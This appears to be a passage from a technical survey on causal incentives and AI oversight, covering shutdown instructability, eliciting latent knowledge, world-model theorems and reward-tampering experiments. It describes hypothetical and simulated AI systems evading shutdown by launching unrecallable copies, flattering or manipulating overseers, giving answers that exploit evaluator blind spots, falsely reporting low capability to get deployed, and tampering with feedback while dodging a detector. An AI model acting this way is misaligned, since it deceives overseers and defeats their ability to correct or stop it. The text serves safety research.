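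To compare utility indifference with causal indifference, suppose the chatbot earns 1 for a conversation that continues and loses 5 if it fails to shut down on request. It can also launch a copy that earns an extra 0.1 but cannot be recalled. Under utility indifference, the chatbot compares 1.1 with 1 and launches the copy. The later penalty doesn't deter it because the compensation offsets the loss. Under causal indifference, launching the copy scores 1.1 in the world where the conversation continues and −5 in the world where shutdown is requested, for a total of −3.9. Not launching it scores 1 and 0, for a total of 1, so the chatbot keeps its ability to shut down.

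Carey and Everitt work out what each method needs in order to meet the three conditions, assuming a large enough penalty for failing to shut down.

| Condition | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| **Obedience** | Achieved only for requests that can actually arise, and only if the system can still obey after its first decision | Achieved for all requests, if any policy can obey |
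| **Vigilance** | Must be assumed | Must be assumed |
| **Caution** | Must be assumed for every policy | Must be assumed for the policies that the method selects |

Utility indifference also requires that both requests have some chance of occurring whatever the system does.

Neither method ensures that the overseer stays vigilant, because a system can impair the overseer's judgement without having an incentive to prevent a shutdown. Suppose flattery earns the chatbot an extra 0.1 for unrelated reasons, and flattered users tend to forget to end conversations that are bad for them. Under either method, the chatbot scores 1.1 if it flatters users and 1 if it doesn't, so it flatters them. Carey constructs a shutdown game of this kind. The game has the same structure as the example of the recommender that radicalises users as a side effect, which path-specific objectives also fail to prevent.

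Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning seems better suited to protecting vigilance, since the system shares the overseer's utility and has an incentive to learn about it. Carey and Everitt show that it produces a shutdown-aligned system under four conditions: the system learns the overseer's values from its observations, it controls whether it shuts down, it knows what the overseer has seen, and the overseer never requests an unnecessary shutdown. The method can fail when these conditions don't hold. In another of Carey's examples, the system gains by manipulating a user in a way that garbles the user's stated preferences, because it expects to decode them. If it is wrong about how the garbling works, it acts on the wrong preference.

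Carey and Everitt propose maximising any chosen reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints. If some policy meets the constraints, the result is shutdown instructable by definition. But vigilance and caution refer to the overseer's true utility, and designers who could write that down could train the system to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and present the constraints as a target for methods that need less information.

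### Why vigilance is the hardest condition

Designers can try to make an AI system obedient and cautious without a complete account of human values. For obedience, they have to specify what counts as shutting down, which is easy for a simple program but harder for a system that runs an electricity network or has delegated its work to other agents. For caution, they can penalise large or irreversible effects.

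Vigilance is different because it depends on the overseer as well as the system. A chatbot with a fixed policy may be shutdown instructable with an attentive user but not with a tired one, so a designer who tests it only on attentive users learns little about its safety for others. The proof of non-obstruction also requires the overseer to be vigilant with probability 1, which no real person can be.

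An overseer doesn't need much information to be vigilant, because it could request shutdown every time. But with more information, it can be vigilant and give up less value. If the users in the example couldn't tell which kind they were, continuing would be worth −0.5 on average, so a vigilant user would always stop the chatbot and get 0. Users who know which kind they are get 0.5 on average, because they can keep the good conversations.

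Advice from other AI systems might help overseers stay vigilant, and so might training a system to explain the consequences of its plans. Carey concludes that the field still needs a theory of how to ensure vigilance, and in particular how to give an AI system an incentive to supply all the information its overseer needs.

### Asking for knowledge that the overseer cannot check

An overseer can ask the system for this information and reward it for good answers, but can reward only what the overseer can check. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the resulting problem "eliciting latent knowledge". They wanted a training method that would make an AI system report what it knows even when nobody can verify the report. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem using causal influence diagrams.

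In the model, the agent receives a question about a variable Y and chooses an answer D. If the people asking cannot observe Y directly, it is latent, and no arrow can run from it to the training reward. The agent may know more about Y than they do because it has extra information or makes better use of the same information. For example, a drone and its operator may receive the same laser measurements, but only the drone can work out the shapes of nearby objects from them.

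Friedl and colleagues describe an agent's beliefs with a second causal model, which may differ from the true one, and this lets them distinguish exactly between truthfulness and honesty. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y, and honest if it gives the value most probable under the agent's own model and observations. A football referee who wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes, and so overrules a correct call, is honest but not truthful.

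If the overseer could always check whether an answer is true, rewarding true answers would also encourage honesty, because an agent that wants to give the true answer does best by giving its best guess. Friedl and colleagues also prove that for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question, the honest answer is the true one. However, this incentive can weaken when the overseer's checks are imperfect.

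### Two theorems about imperfect evaluators

Friedl and colleagues represent these checks by adding an evaluator E, the person or mechanism that decides what the right answer was. The agent's reward is 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's and 0 otherwise. They compare an honest agent with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe.

Suppose an agent labels computer programs as correct or faulty, and a human engineer evaluates its labels. The engineer labels all 100 training programs accurately, so an honest agent and an evaluation simulator both score 100. After training, the agent sees 100 new programs, 10 of which contain a subtle fault that the engineer would overlook. The honest agent calls these 10 programs faulty, while the simulator calls them correct.

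Including the 10 programs in training would have made matters worse. The engineer would have marked them as correct, so the honest agent would have scored 90 and the simulator 100. One of the paper's theorems generalises this case. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that always chooses optimally is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's answer differs from its best guess about the truth. Occasional random slips don't count, because the agent can't predict them and still does best by giving the true answer.

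The main theorem covers training without any mistakes. It concerns "distributions", which are sets of circumstances that the agent might face, such as weather reports from a hotter country. An agent is robustly capable on some distributions if it follows an optimal policy in each of them. The theorem has four premises:

1. The training reward depends on whether the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
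2. The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions.
3. The evaluator makes mistakes on at least one other distribution.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions. In other words, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Under these premises, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

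The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of giving the answer the evaluator will accept. When the evaluator makes no mistakes, exactly the same policies are optimal for both goals. An agent that pursues the evaluator's approval everywhere is therefore robustly capable on the training distributions, and an indifferent training strategy could produce it. On a distribution where the evaluator errs, this agent gives the wrong answer that the evaluator accepts. As in the other theorem, this requires that the agent can predict the error.

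Such an agent may simply have learned to give acceptable answers, without intending to deceive anyone in Ward and colleagues' sense of the term.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that training *may* produce a simulator, so training could still usually produce an honest agent. The result also depends mostly on the premise of indifference, that training could return any agent with a perfect record. Given that premise, the proof only needs one dishonest agent with a perfect record. The paper usefully proves that such an agent exists whenever the evaluator has a predictable blind spot outside training.

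Some of the other assumptions make the problem easier than it is. Under these assumptions, the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, each question clearly refers to one of those variables, and the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. Honesty would be harder to define, let alone to train, if the agent used concepts that people lack.

### How real training might escape

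Developers may be able to avoid the premise of indifference, because training algorithms don't choose at random among the agents that fit the data. If an honest agent is easier to learn than one that models the engineer's oversights, training might favour honesty. But the opposite is also possible, since the engineer's judgement may be simpler to learn than the truth about complicated programs. Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as covering every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour. Such a strategy could still reliably favour honest agents, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it if the developers had good reason to know this.

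Feedback based on a system's internal computations could also distinguish an honest agent from a simulator that gives identical answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to provide this feedback, although the system could then gain by disguising its reasoning.

Another approach is to let the evaluator observe more, since a variable that is latent today may become observable with better instruments. Neptune was latent for astronomers, who had only inferred its position, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, developers could run a program for a year to find out whether it was faulty, then use the result in training. Each improvement leaves fewer questions on which the two agents differ, but the third premise still holds unless the evaluator can answer every question the agent might face.

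The theorem about learnable mistakes may be more relevant to current practice, because human evaluators make predictable errors. Its conclusion is also stronger, since it covers every robustly capable agent. But real systems aren't perfectly capable, and a system that can't predict an evaluator's mistakes can't exploit them. The proof also assumes that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward, whereas an overseer usually asks questions to act on the answers.

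Existing methods for extracting private information don't solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which requires honest answers when nobody will check them and the system gets no reward for them. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best to reveal what the item is worth to them, but only because the auctioneer gives the winner the item. Scoring rules for forecasters work only if somebody finds out what happened.

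### An overseer who sees less

Both lines of work apply when an overseer relies on the system's answers to decide whether to stop it. Suppose the chatbot gives advice that is equally likely to be sound, worth 1 to the user, or unsound, worth −2. The chatbot knows which it is, but the user can't tell and would believe it was sound. The user asks the chatbot whether the advice is sound before continuing. An honest chatbot says when its advice is unsound, so the user stops it in those cases and gets 0.5 on average. An evaluation simulator always says that the advice is sound, and a user who trusts it gets −0.5 on average.

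A user who ignores the answer and always stops the chatbot gets 0. This option is safe as long as the chatbot is obedient and cautious, however little the user knows. So an overseer who sees less than the AI system can still avoid harm, but only by giving up the benefits of any work the overseer can't check.

To do better, the overseer needs some confidence in the system's honesty. Let p be the probability that training has produced an honest chatbot. A user who continues whenever the chatbot says its advice is sound gets 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5 on average. This is better than always stopping the chatbot if p is above 0.5. At p = 0.9, the average is 0.4.

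The impossibility theorem implies that the developers can't guarantee that p is 1, but it doesn't establish whether p is closer to 0.9 or 0.1. Further tests on questions the overseer can check won't settle this either, because the honest chatbot and the simulator answer them all the same way. An overseer who overestimates p will let the chatbot continue when stopping it would be better, and so will fail to be vigilant.

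## What must hold for a diagram to predict a trained system

The theorem about honest answers doesn't determine which of two chatbots training will produce. The other proofs have a similar limitation, because they concern agents that are optimal for a given diagram, whereas developers train neural networks. Several conditions must hold before a modeller can conclude from an incentive in the diagram that the trained model will act on it. Training must find a policy that exploits the incentive, and the system can exploit it deliberately only if it has learned how its actions affect the overseer. The modeller must also have treated the right part of the system as the agent, allowed for any difference in how the AI system and the overseer see their situation, and drawn the variables and arrows that matter.

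### Learned policies and optimal policies

In the report example, flattery earns 2 and a plain report earns 1, so every optimal policy flatters. Training adjusts a network in small steps, strengthening whatever led to high ratings among the reports the network happened to write, rather than calculating an optimal policy. Suppose an assistant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of flattering in each report until a rater first rewards it for flattery. After 1,000 training reports, there is still a 90% chance that the assistant has never tried flattery. After 100,000, it almost certainly has, even though the diagram and its incentive are the same in both cases.

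The size of the margin also matters. If flattery earned a rating of 1.01 instead of 2, a network could write only plain reports and still be within 1% of the best possible rating.

The essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) raises a deeper objection, that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming its goal. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the network's weights. After training, the network has whatever habits and aims those changes produced, and many different aims would have earned the same ratings. One assistant might flatter to get a high rating, another because it aims to please its reader, and a third out of habit. All three earn 2 on every training report, so no one can tell them apart by their ratings. If raters later stop rewarding flattery, only the first assistant has a reason to change.

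The objection is strongest for reward tampering. Suppose an assistant could edit the file that stores its ratings. Editing would earn the most reward, so the diagram contains a control incentive on the file. But if the assistant never edits the file during training, no reward strengthens editing. And if training has given it the aim of writing accurate reports, a capable assistant may leave the file alone because it foresees that editing would make later training strengthen the wrong behaviour. It would then resemble the agent in the grid of rocks and diamonds that judges the future by its current reward function. On this view, greater intelligence alone doesn't make a system pursue reward.

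Defenders of incentive analysis can reply that an incentive describes what training selects for. When behaviour that gains reward by influencing the overseer appears during training, training strengthens it, whatever the network's aims. More capable systems can find more ways to gain reward like this, and longer training leaves fewer of them untried. *Discovering Agents* supports this reply by treating the training process as part of the agent. The frozen network doesn't respond to a change in how ratings work, but training under the changed ratings would have produced a different network.

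The reply is convincing for flattery, which can appear in any ordinary report and is rewarded by raters at once. The assistant will probably learn it in training, and the diagram then predicts what the assistant does during training and in similar situations afterwards. The objection is stronger for tampering that never occurs in training. In that case, the diagram predicts the system's behaviour only if the system has come to pursue reward itself, and no diagram can establish that. It is an empirical question whether greater capability would bring a system closer to the optimal policy for its training reward or make it better at pursuing some other aim.

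### What the system must know about its overseer

An assistant can flatter a rater out of habit, without understanding the rater. To influence the rater deliberately in new situations, it must have learned that flattery creates goodwill and that goodwill raises ratings. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that certain agents must learn such causal facts.

Their theorem concerns an agent with one decision and one utility, in an environment that outside interventions can change. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no further training. The interventions are local, meaning each changes a variable by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a constant. If the agent chooses optimally under every random mixture of such interventions, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables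 that affect its utility. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, as when a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average.

A simple bet illustrates the method of proof. An agent earns 1 for correctly betting whether a road is wet or dry, and the road is wet with probability 0.2. An experimenter who doesn't know this probability announces that a water truck will soak the road with probability m. The road is then wet with probability 0.2 + 0.8m, so an optimal agent switches its bet from dry to wet when m passes 0.375. The experimenter can find this switching point by varying m and watching the agent's bets, then work backwards to 0.2. If the switching point moves when the experimenter also makes it rain, then rain affects the road, and the diagram needs an arrow from rain to the road.

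An experimenter can infer less from an agent that isn't quite optimal. If the agent may give up to 0.1 in expected winnings, it can switch anywhere between m = 0.31 and m = 0.44, so the experimenter's estimate can fall anywhere from 0.11 to 0.27. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the loss when the loss is small, and that weak causal links may go undetected. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model has enough information to find good policies for any objective that depends on the same variables. A system could therefore use what it learns on one task to pursue a quite different objective.

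The theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the rest of the environment. This matters for oversight because an assistant that flatters a rater changes the rater's goodwill, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies their proofs. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which, judging by its title, addresses this gap.

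A second result does allow the agent's actions to change the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of a sequence of up to n subgoals. The agent sees the full state of its environment, the rules of the environment stay fixed, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent's success rate on each goal falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its actions can then estimate P with an error of at most

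√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals with 11 subgoals and 0.024 for goals with 1,001.

The method gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose an action works 30% of the time. The agent can commit to making it work either at most k times in 100 attempts or more than k times. It does better to choose "more than k" when k is below 30 and "at most k" when k is 30 or more, so we can infer the 30% from the value of k at which the agent's choice switches.

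This conclusion does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal for every one-step goal, we can learn nothing useful about the probabilities from its policy. So an assistant that learned only to earn the next rating need not contain a model of its rater.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments they can only partly observe, which better describes a system that must guess at an overseer's mood. Suppose the agent can achieve the easier of two goals with probability 0.6 and the harder one with probability 0.4, and is at most 10% worse than the best policy. It must then choose the easier goal at least 70% of the time, so repeated trials still reveal which goal is easier. Cifuentes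 also showed that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

These theorems use "world model" in a weak sense. They show that an outsider could reconstruct the probabilities from the agent's choices, which doesn't mean that the network stores them in a recognisable form or uses them when it acts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is ambiguous and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. The 2025 theorem recovers how each action changes the state as a whole, but it doesn't establish which part of the new state caused which other part, which a modeller needs to know to draw the path through goodwill.

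### Carey's reservations

Carey considers whether designers could use the causal knowledge in Richens and Everitt's theorem to shape an AI system's incentives, and gives three reasons for caution:

- **Real systems aren't fully general.** They can't respond well to every possible change in their environment, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they have a complete causal model.
- **Their knowledge is hard to extract.** It may be spread over thousands or millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or change it.
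- **The theorem doesn't supply counterfactual knowledge.** It covers the effects of interventions, whereas the definition of a control incentive uses a counterfactual.

Richens and Everitt partly answer the first point, since they expect agents that can handle fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model. A system may also know a lot about raters and little else, which would be enough for it to flatter them.

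There has been some progress on the second. In simulations, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from agents that were much less competent than the theorem requires, though their method only works on a system that can be given any goal the experimenter chooses. Richens and Everitt cite work in which researchers found a representation of the board inside a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match. But an Othello board is much easier to recognise in a network than a belief about what pleases a rater.

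The third reservation still stands, but it is more of a problem for designers than for the AI system. An assistant can exploit goodwill once it has learned from ordinary experience that flattery scores higher than a plain report. Designers need the counterfactual to measure the incentive or to remove it with a path-specific objective, and experiments generally can't provide that counterfactual when the system acts over several steps. A system could therefore learn to manipulate its overseer even if nobody, including the system, could calculate the path-specific score that would prevent it.

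### Finding the agent

A diagram predicts little if the modeller puts the square in the wrong place. *Discovering Agents* proposes finding the right place by experiment. The modeller changes how some variable works, lets the system adapt, and checks whether its behaviour changes.

The paper's example is a mouse that chooses whether to go left or right across ice. The mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right finds it 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. If an experimenter alters the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts choosing left. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe doesn't adapt when the pipe gets wider, so it isn't an agent.

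A further experiment separates the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice. This shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. A variable counts as a utility if the agent still adapts to changes in what determines it after the experimenter has cut all its effects on other variables.

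Most machine-learning systems adapt through retraining. If developers reduce the weight on goodwill from 2 to 0.5 and retrain the assistant, it should switch to plain reports, so the assistant and its training process together pass the test. The frozen assistant generally fails because it goes on flattering. Similarly, a thermostat doesn't adapt if somebody turns the heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. A frozen language model might still pass on its own if it wrote plainer reports after reading that the rater now ignored flattery. The paper treats people as agents partly because we can tell them about such changes.

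This test identified a network's internal activity, rather than its output, as the decision when an interpreter reads that activity. The result depends on which variables are in the diagram. If the modeller leaves out the internal activity, the output adapts to retraining and becomes the decision. *Discovering Agents* accepts this dependence and treats the choice of variables as a frame for describing the system. The result also depends on which internal activity the modeller picks. If it comes from a middle layer, retraining will usually change the later layers too, and the test may then mark both the activity and the output as decisions.

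Diagrams with and without the system's internal activity can both be correct, but only a diagram that includes the activity can show an incentive to disguise it. If the overseer's feedback depends on an interpreter's reading of that activity, the modeller should include it.

The test can also reveal a wrong choice of agent, like the one that hid the Q-learner's control incentive. In an actor-critic system, the critic is trained to estimate the reward for each action accurately, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. A modeller who treats only the critic as an agent finds no control incentive on the state of the world. The test identifies both components as agents, so the single-agent criterion no longer applies. But if the modeller merges the components into one agent, the control incentives on the state of the world and the reward reappear.

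The test itself makes two demanding assumptions, that experimenters can change how every variable works and that every agent plays a best response after each change. If a retrained assistant fails to adapt, it may have no goal that the change affects, or it may have learned badly. So the test is still affected by the gap between optimal and learned policies. It is also expensive, since each change requires another round of training.

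### When the players disagree about the game

In a standard causal game, every player knows what the game is, knows that the others know it, and so on. But an AI system may be wrong about what its overseer wants or can see. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends multi-agent influence diagrams to such cases. Each player has beliefs about which game they are in, and each possible game includes the other players' beliefs.

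In one example, an AI system has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability otherwise. It reports its capability to a human, who decides whether to deploy it. The system gains 1 if the human deploys it and loses 1 if not. The human gets 0 for not deploying it. The human is testing for honesty, but the system thinks the test is for dangerous capabilities.

| | Actual game | Game the AI system believes in |
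|---|---|---|
| **What the human sees** | capability and report | report only |
| **Human's payoff for deploying** | 1 if the report is honest, −5 if not | 1 if capability is low, −5 if high |
| **System's best policy** | report honestly | always report low capability |

The system always reports low capability and expects the human to always deploy it. The human sees through the false reports and doesn't deploy the system when its capability is high. On average the system gets 0.8 instead of the 1 it expected, and the human gets 0.9 instead of the 1 that honest reports would have given. A designer who analysed only the actual game would have predicted honesty, because the incentive that explains the system's behaviour exists only in the game it believes in.

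The economist John Harsanyi's standard treatment of incomplete information assumes that players start with the same beliefs and differ only because they have observed different things. Foxabbott and colleagues drop this assumption, which in their example would give the actual game a probability of zero. They prove that Nash equilibria still exist under standard conditions, but argue that these equilibria can be unreasonable. An equilibrium must specify what the human would do in the game the system believes it is playing. The human is certain that this game isn't real, so any behaviour in it counts as a best response, even tossing a coin. If the equilibrium specifies a coin toss, the system must expect one from a human it believes is rational.

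Their alternative starts from the deepest belief and works outwards. Suppose the system believes the human expects honest reports. It then expects the human to deploy it only after a report of low capability, so it always reports low capability. The human in fact foresees this and deploys the system only when its report is true.

The prediction depends on the assumption at the deepest level. If the system instead believed that the human expected it always to report low capability, the human in the imagined game would still deploy it after such a report, for an average payoff of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. But that human would never expect a report of high capability, so the model would need another assumption about how the human would react to one. The method does not identify which beliefs a real system has.

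The full structure, with its games inside beliefs, also has no single graph. A modeller can look for control incentives in each believed diagram separately, but has no graphical criterion for the whole. Foxabbott and colleagues hope that their models will clarify how to get an AI system to report what it knows when it and its overseer describe the world differently, but leave that problem to future work.

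### Omitted arrows and variables

Even if everyone agrees about the game, the modeller's diagram may be wrong in a way that ordinary observation can't reveal. Carey gives an example with three variables. A decision D is 0 or 1, a second variable W copies it, and the utility is U = W + D. Another modeller leaves out the arrow from W to U and writes U = 2D.

For a rater, let D = 1 mean that the report has a friendly tone, which creates goodwill W and also makes the report easier to read. The two models give the same rating for every choice of tone, so no one can tell them apart from past reports. Their predictions differ only when something other than tone changes the rater's goodwill.

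| | Rating if U = W + D | Rating if U = 2D |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral tone** | 0 | 0 |
| **Friendly tone** | 2 | 2 |
| **Friendly tone, goodwill held at 0** | 1 | 2 |
| **Neutral tone with a gift that raises goodwill to 3** | 3 | 0 |

The third row tests for a control incentive. In the correct model, the rating falls from 2 to 1 when goodwill takes the value it would have had under a neutral tone, so the assistant has an incentive to control goodwill. In the other model, the rating stays at 2, so its modeller concludes that the assistant has no such incentive. The last row adds an option to Carey's case to show a possible consequence of this mistake. If the assistant becomes able to send gifts, this modeller expects it not to send any, but a gift is now the best way to raise its rating.

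This omission is easy to correct once someone thinks of changing goodwill separately. Omissions are harder to find when they concern how a variable came to work as it does. For example, the diagram for the recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks has no path from users' later opinions to its reward. Suppose designers fit the click model to past users, 60% of whom clicked on an angry post and 50% on a calm one. Only 40% would have clicked on the angry post if it hadn't changed some users' opinions by making them angrier. The recommender learns to show the angry post, but it would learn to show the calm one if the designers repeated the whole process, including fitting the click model, with users whose opinions didn't change.

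This recommender influences opinions in a goal-directed way by the test in *Discovering Agents*, because it adapts to how people's opinions respond to its posts. The missing arrow runs between mechanism variables, from how opinions change to how the model predicts clicks. *Discovering Agents* concludes that modellers can trust the graphical criterion only if decisions are the only variables whose mechanism variables have incoming arrows. A reward model fitted to human ratings seems to break this condition too, because how it scores reports depends on how the raters responded to flattery. Designers can check for such an arrow by holding simulated users' opinions fixed, which they can't do with real people.

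## Experiments in simulated environments

Experimenters can easily hold simulated users' opinions fixed because they write the functions that determine those opinions. They know the whole causal graph, so they can add or remove a single path, retrain the system and see whether its behaviour changes as the theory predicts. The main experiments, from 2020 to 2023, use small systems that learn from scratch. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 use language models as the agents or the users.

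### Feedback on an action not taken

An agent that gets feedback on what it has just done can gain from an action that corrupts the feedback. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a remedy in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the agent's policy picks two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, and training makes the action it asked about more or less likely depending on the overseer's approval. The overseer is supposed to consider an action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximise immediate approval.

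Suppose the overseer gives 1 for working and 0 for pressing a button that adds 10 to the next feedback. An ordinary agent receives 1 when it works and 10 when it presses the button, so it learns to press. A decoupled agent that chooses each action half the time receives the extra 10 on half of its feedback, whichever action it asked about. Its feedback averages 6 for working and 5 for pressing, so it learns to work.

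More generally, the approval that the agent observes for an action k is

δ(s, k) + c

where δ(s, k) is the overseer's true approval of k in state s, and c is the corruption caused by the action the agent actually took. Because the agent picks the two actions independently, c adds the same amount on average to every k and doesn't change their order. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update is then the same as it would be without corruption, at least for the version of their method that adjusts the policy directly (a "policy gradient" method).

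The proof assumes that c doesn't depend on which action the agent asks about. A flattering report would meet this condition if it put the rater in a good mood that raised every rating equally, but not if it convinced the rater that flattery is good, because that would raise approval for flattery in particular. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings.

The method was tested in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. In the main task, small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

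| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary reinforcement learning** | 78% | 1.0 |
| **Ordinary, with a tampering detector** | 84% | 1.2 |
| **Approval of the action taken (Q-learning)** | 26% | 9.5 |
| **Decoupled approval (Q-learning)** | 12% | 11.9 |
| **Approval of the action taken (policy gradient)** | 18% | 13.4 |
| **Decoupled approval (policy gradient)** | 6% | 13.7 |
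| **Reward that the agent cannot corrupt** | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so it presumably disturbed them by accident. The better of the two decoupled agents disturbed them no more often than this agent did.

Most of the fall from 78% came from using immediate approval, before any decoupling. Agents trained on approval of their own actions didn't seek out chances to tamper, but they tampered when they came across a block on the way to the apples. This fits the theorem in *MONA*, since removing the paths to later rewards leaves the path to the current approval. Decoupling then cut the rate from 18% to 6% with one algorithm and from 26% to 12% with the other. Each figure averages only two training runs, although the approval agents' tampering rates varied little between runs.

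The tampering detector failed for a different reason. It detected every previously unseen case of tampering by an ordinary agent. But when Uesato and colleagues trained an agent with the detector's output as a penalty, the agent learned to go back and forth between the blocks, moving each one slightly. It tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. The path from tampering to feedback was still there, so training could reinforce tampering that the detector missed.

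Tampering can also depend on the learning algorithm. The Q-learning version of decoupled approval corrects for asking about some actions more often than others. Without this correction, tampering rose from 12% to 19%, although the overseer's feedback was the same. A diagram with this feedback as the agent's utility would be identical in both cases. Uesato and colleagues therefore analyse what the algorithm converges to, rather than assuming that it maximises a particular utility.

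The agents also had an unusually good overseer, a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. It could therefore judge the long-term value of actions that the agent never took, which people would find harder. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces *MONA*'s finding in a simulated task where ordinary reinforcement learning leads to reward hacking, then tests approval from a learned model. Agents trained on this learned approval haven't yet matched the capability of agents with ideal approval.

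Other recent experiments give the agent a new way to tamper. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), agents in a small grid receive an extra, internally generated reward that helps them learn a task with a locked door. All 20 training runs solved the task. Only 4 of 20 solved it when agents could tamper with the extra reward through a free reset action, which they typically used more than 45 times per episode. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies similar behaviour in two grid tasks with a single learning algorithm, and warns that real systems may expose their reward channels differently.

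### A recommender that changes its users

The overseer in REALab has no preferences that the agent can change. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, simulated a news recommender whose users do. There are 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each type of user has a loyalty, which determines how often those users visit, and some level of interest in each type of article. Whenever the recommender shows article y to a user of type x, the simulation makes two changes:

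new loyalty of x = old loyalty of x + 0.03 × (interest of x in y)

new interest of x in y = old interest of x in y + 0.003

It then rescales the interests of x, so that more interest in one article means less in the others.

The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article a user will click on. It can become more accurate by learning what users like, by making their tastes more predictable, or by attracting more users who are already predictable. Ordinary training doesn't reward the last two, because each update depends only on the current prediction.

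Population-based training can reward a recommender for changing its users. It trains many recommenders side by side, each with its own copy of the users, and regularly replaces the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. A recommender whose past choices have made its users predictable is therefore less likely to be replaced. Krueger and colleagues describe the incentive to change users as "hidden" under ordinary training and "revealed" by population-based training, although the users and the measure of accuracy are the same in both.

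With 20 recommenders and a selection step after every 10 updates, population-based training improved accuracy faster. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the user base usually shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. At the same level of accuracy, selection produced more drift among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, but less among those below that level. An experiment with weak learners could therefore have missed the incentive.

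Krueger and colleagues proposed hiding the incentive again through context-swapping, which moves each recommender to a different copy of the users at every step. If a recommender makes its users more predictable, the next recommender assigned to them gets the benefit.

The first experiment used a simple game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step, so an agent trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate. Agents with ordinary training almost never did, but agents trained in large populations with a selection step often learned to. Context-swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in one case with a small population and frequent selection.

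Q-learning could also have caused the cooperation without selection. On its own, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. A Q-learner usually repeats its last move, so it tends to be cooperating when the reward for its earlier cooperation arrives. It can then credit the current move with a reward that the previous move earned.

In the recommender simulation, context-swapping had no significant effect on the drift when combined with population-based training. The groups of users become less alike over time, so a policy that works for one group may not work for the next. Farquhar and colleagues add that each recommender eventually returns to users it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

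### Slower drift without safety

In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation to test path-specific objectives. They treated users' interests as the delicate state and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a recommender may try to win repeat visits by giving good service but shouldn't try to change people's tastes. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, again with selection every 10 steps, and they averaged results over 100 random seeds.

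They changed the score used for selection from the clicks a recommender actually received to the clicks it would have received if users' interests had followed the natural distribution. They tried all three ways of estimating it: with interests fixed at their starting values, with a random recommender as the default policy, and with a rule that made each user's favourite topic slightly more popular at every step.

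All three versions slowed the drift in interests by a similar amount, with the one based on a random recommender doing slightly better. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before (as intended), and training took less than 15% longer. Context-swapping also slowed the drift at first, but later it made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more drift.

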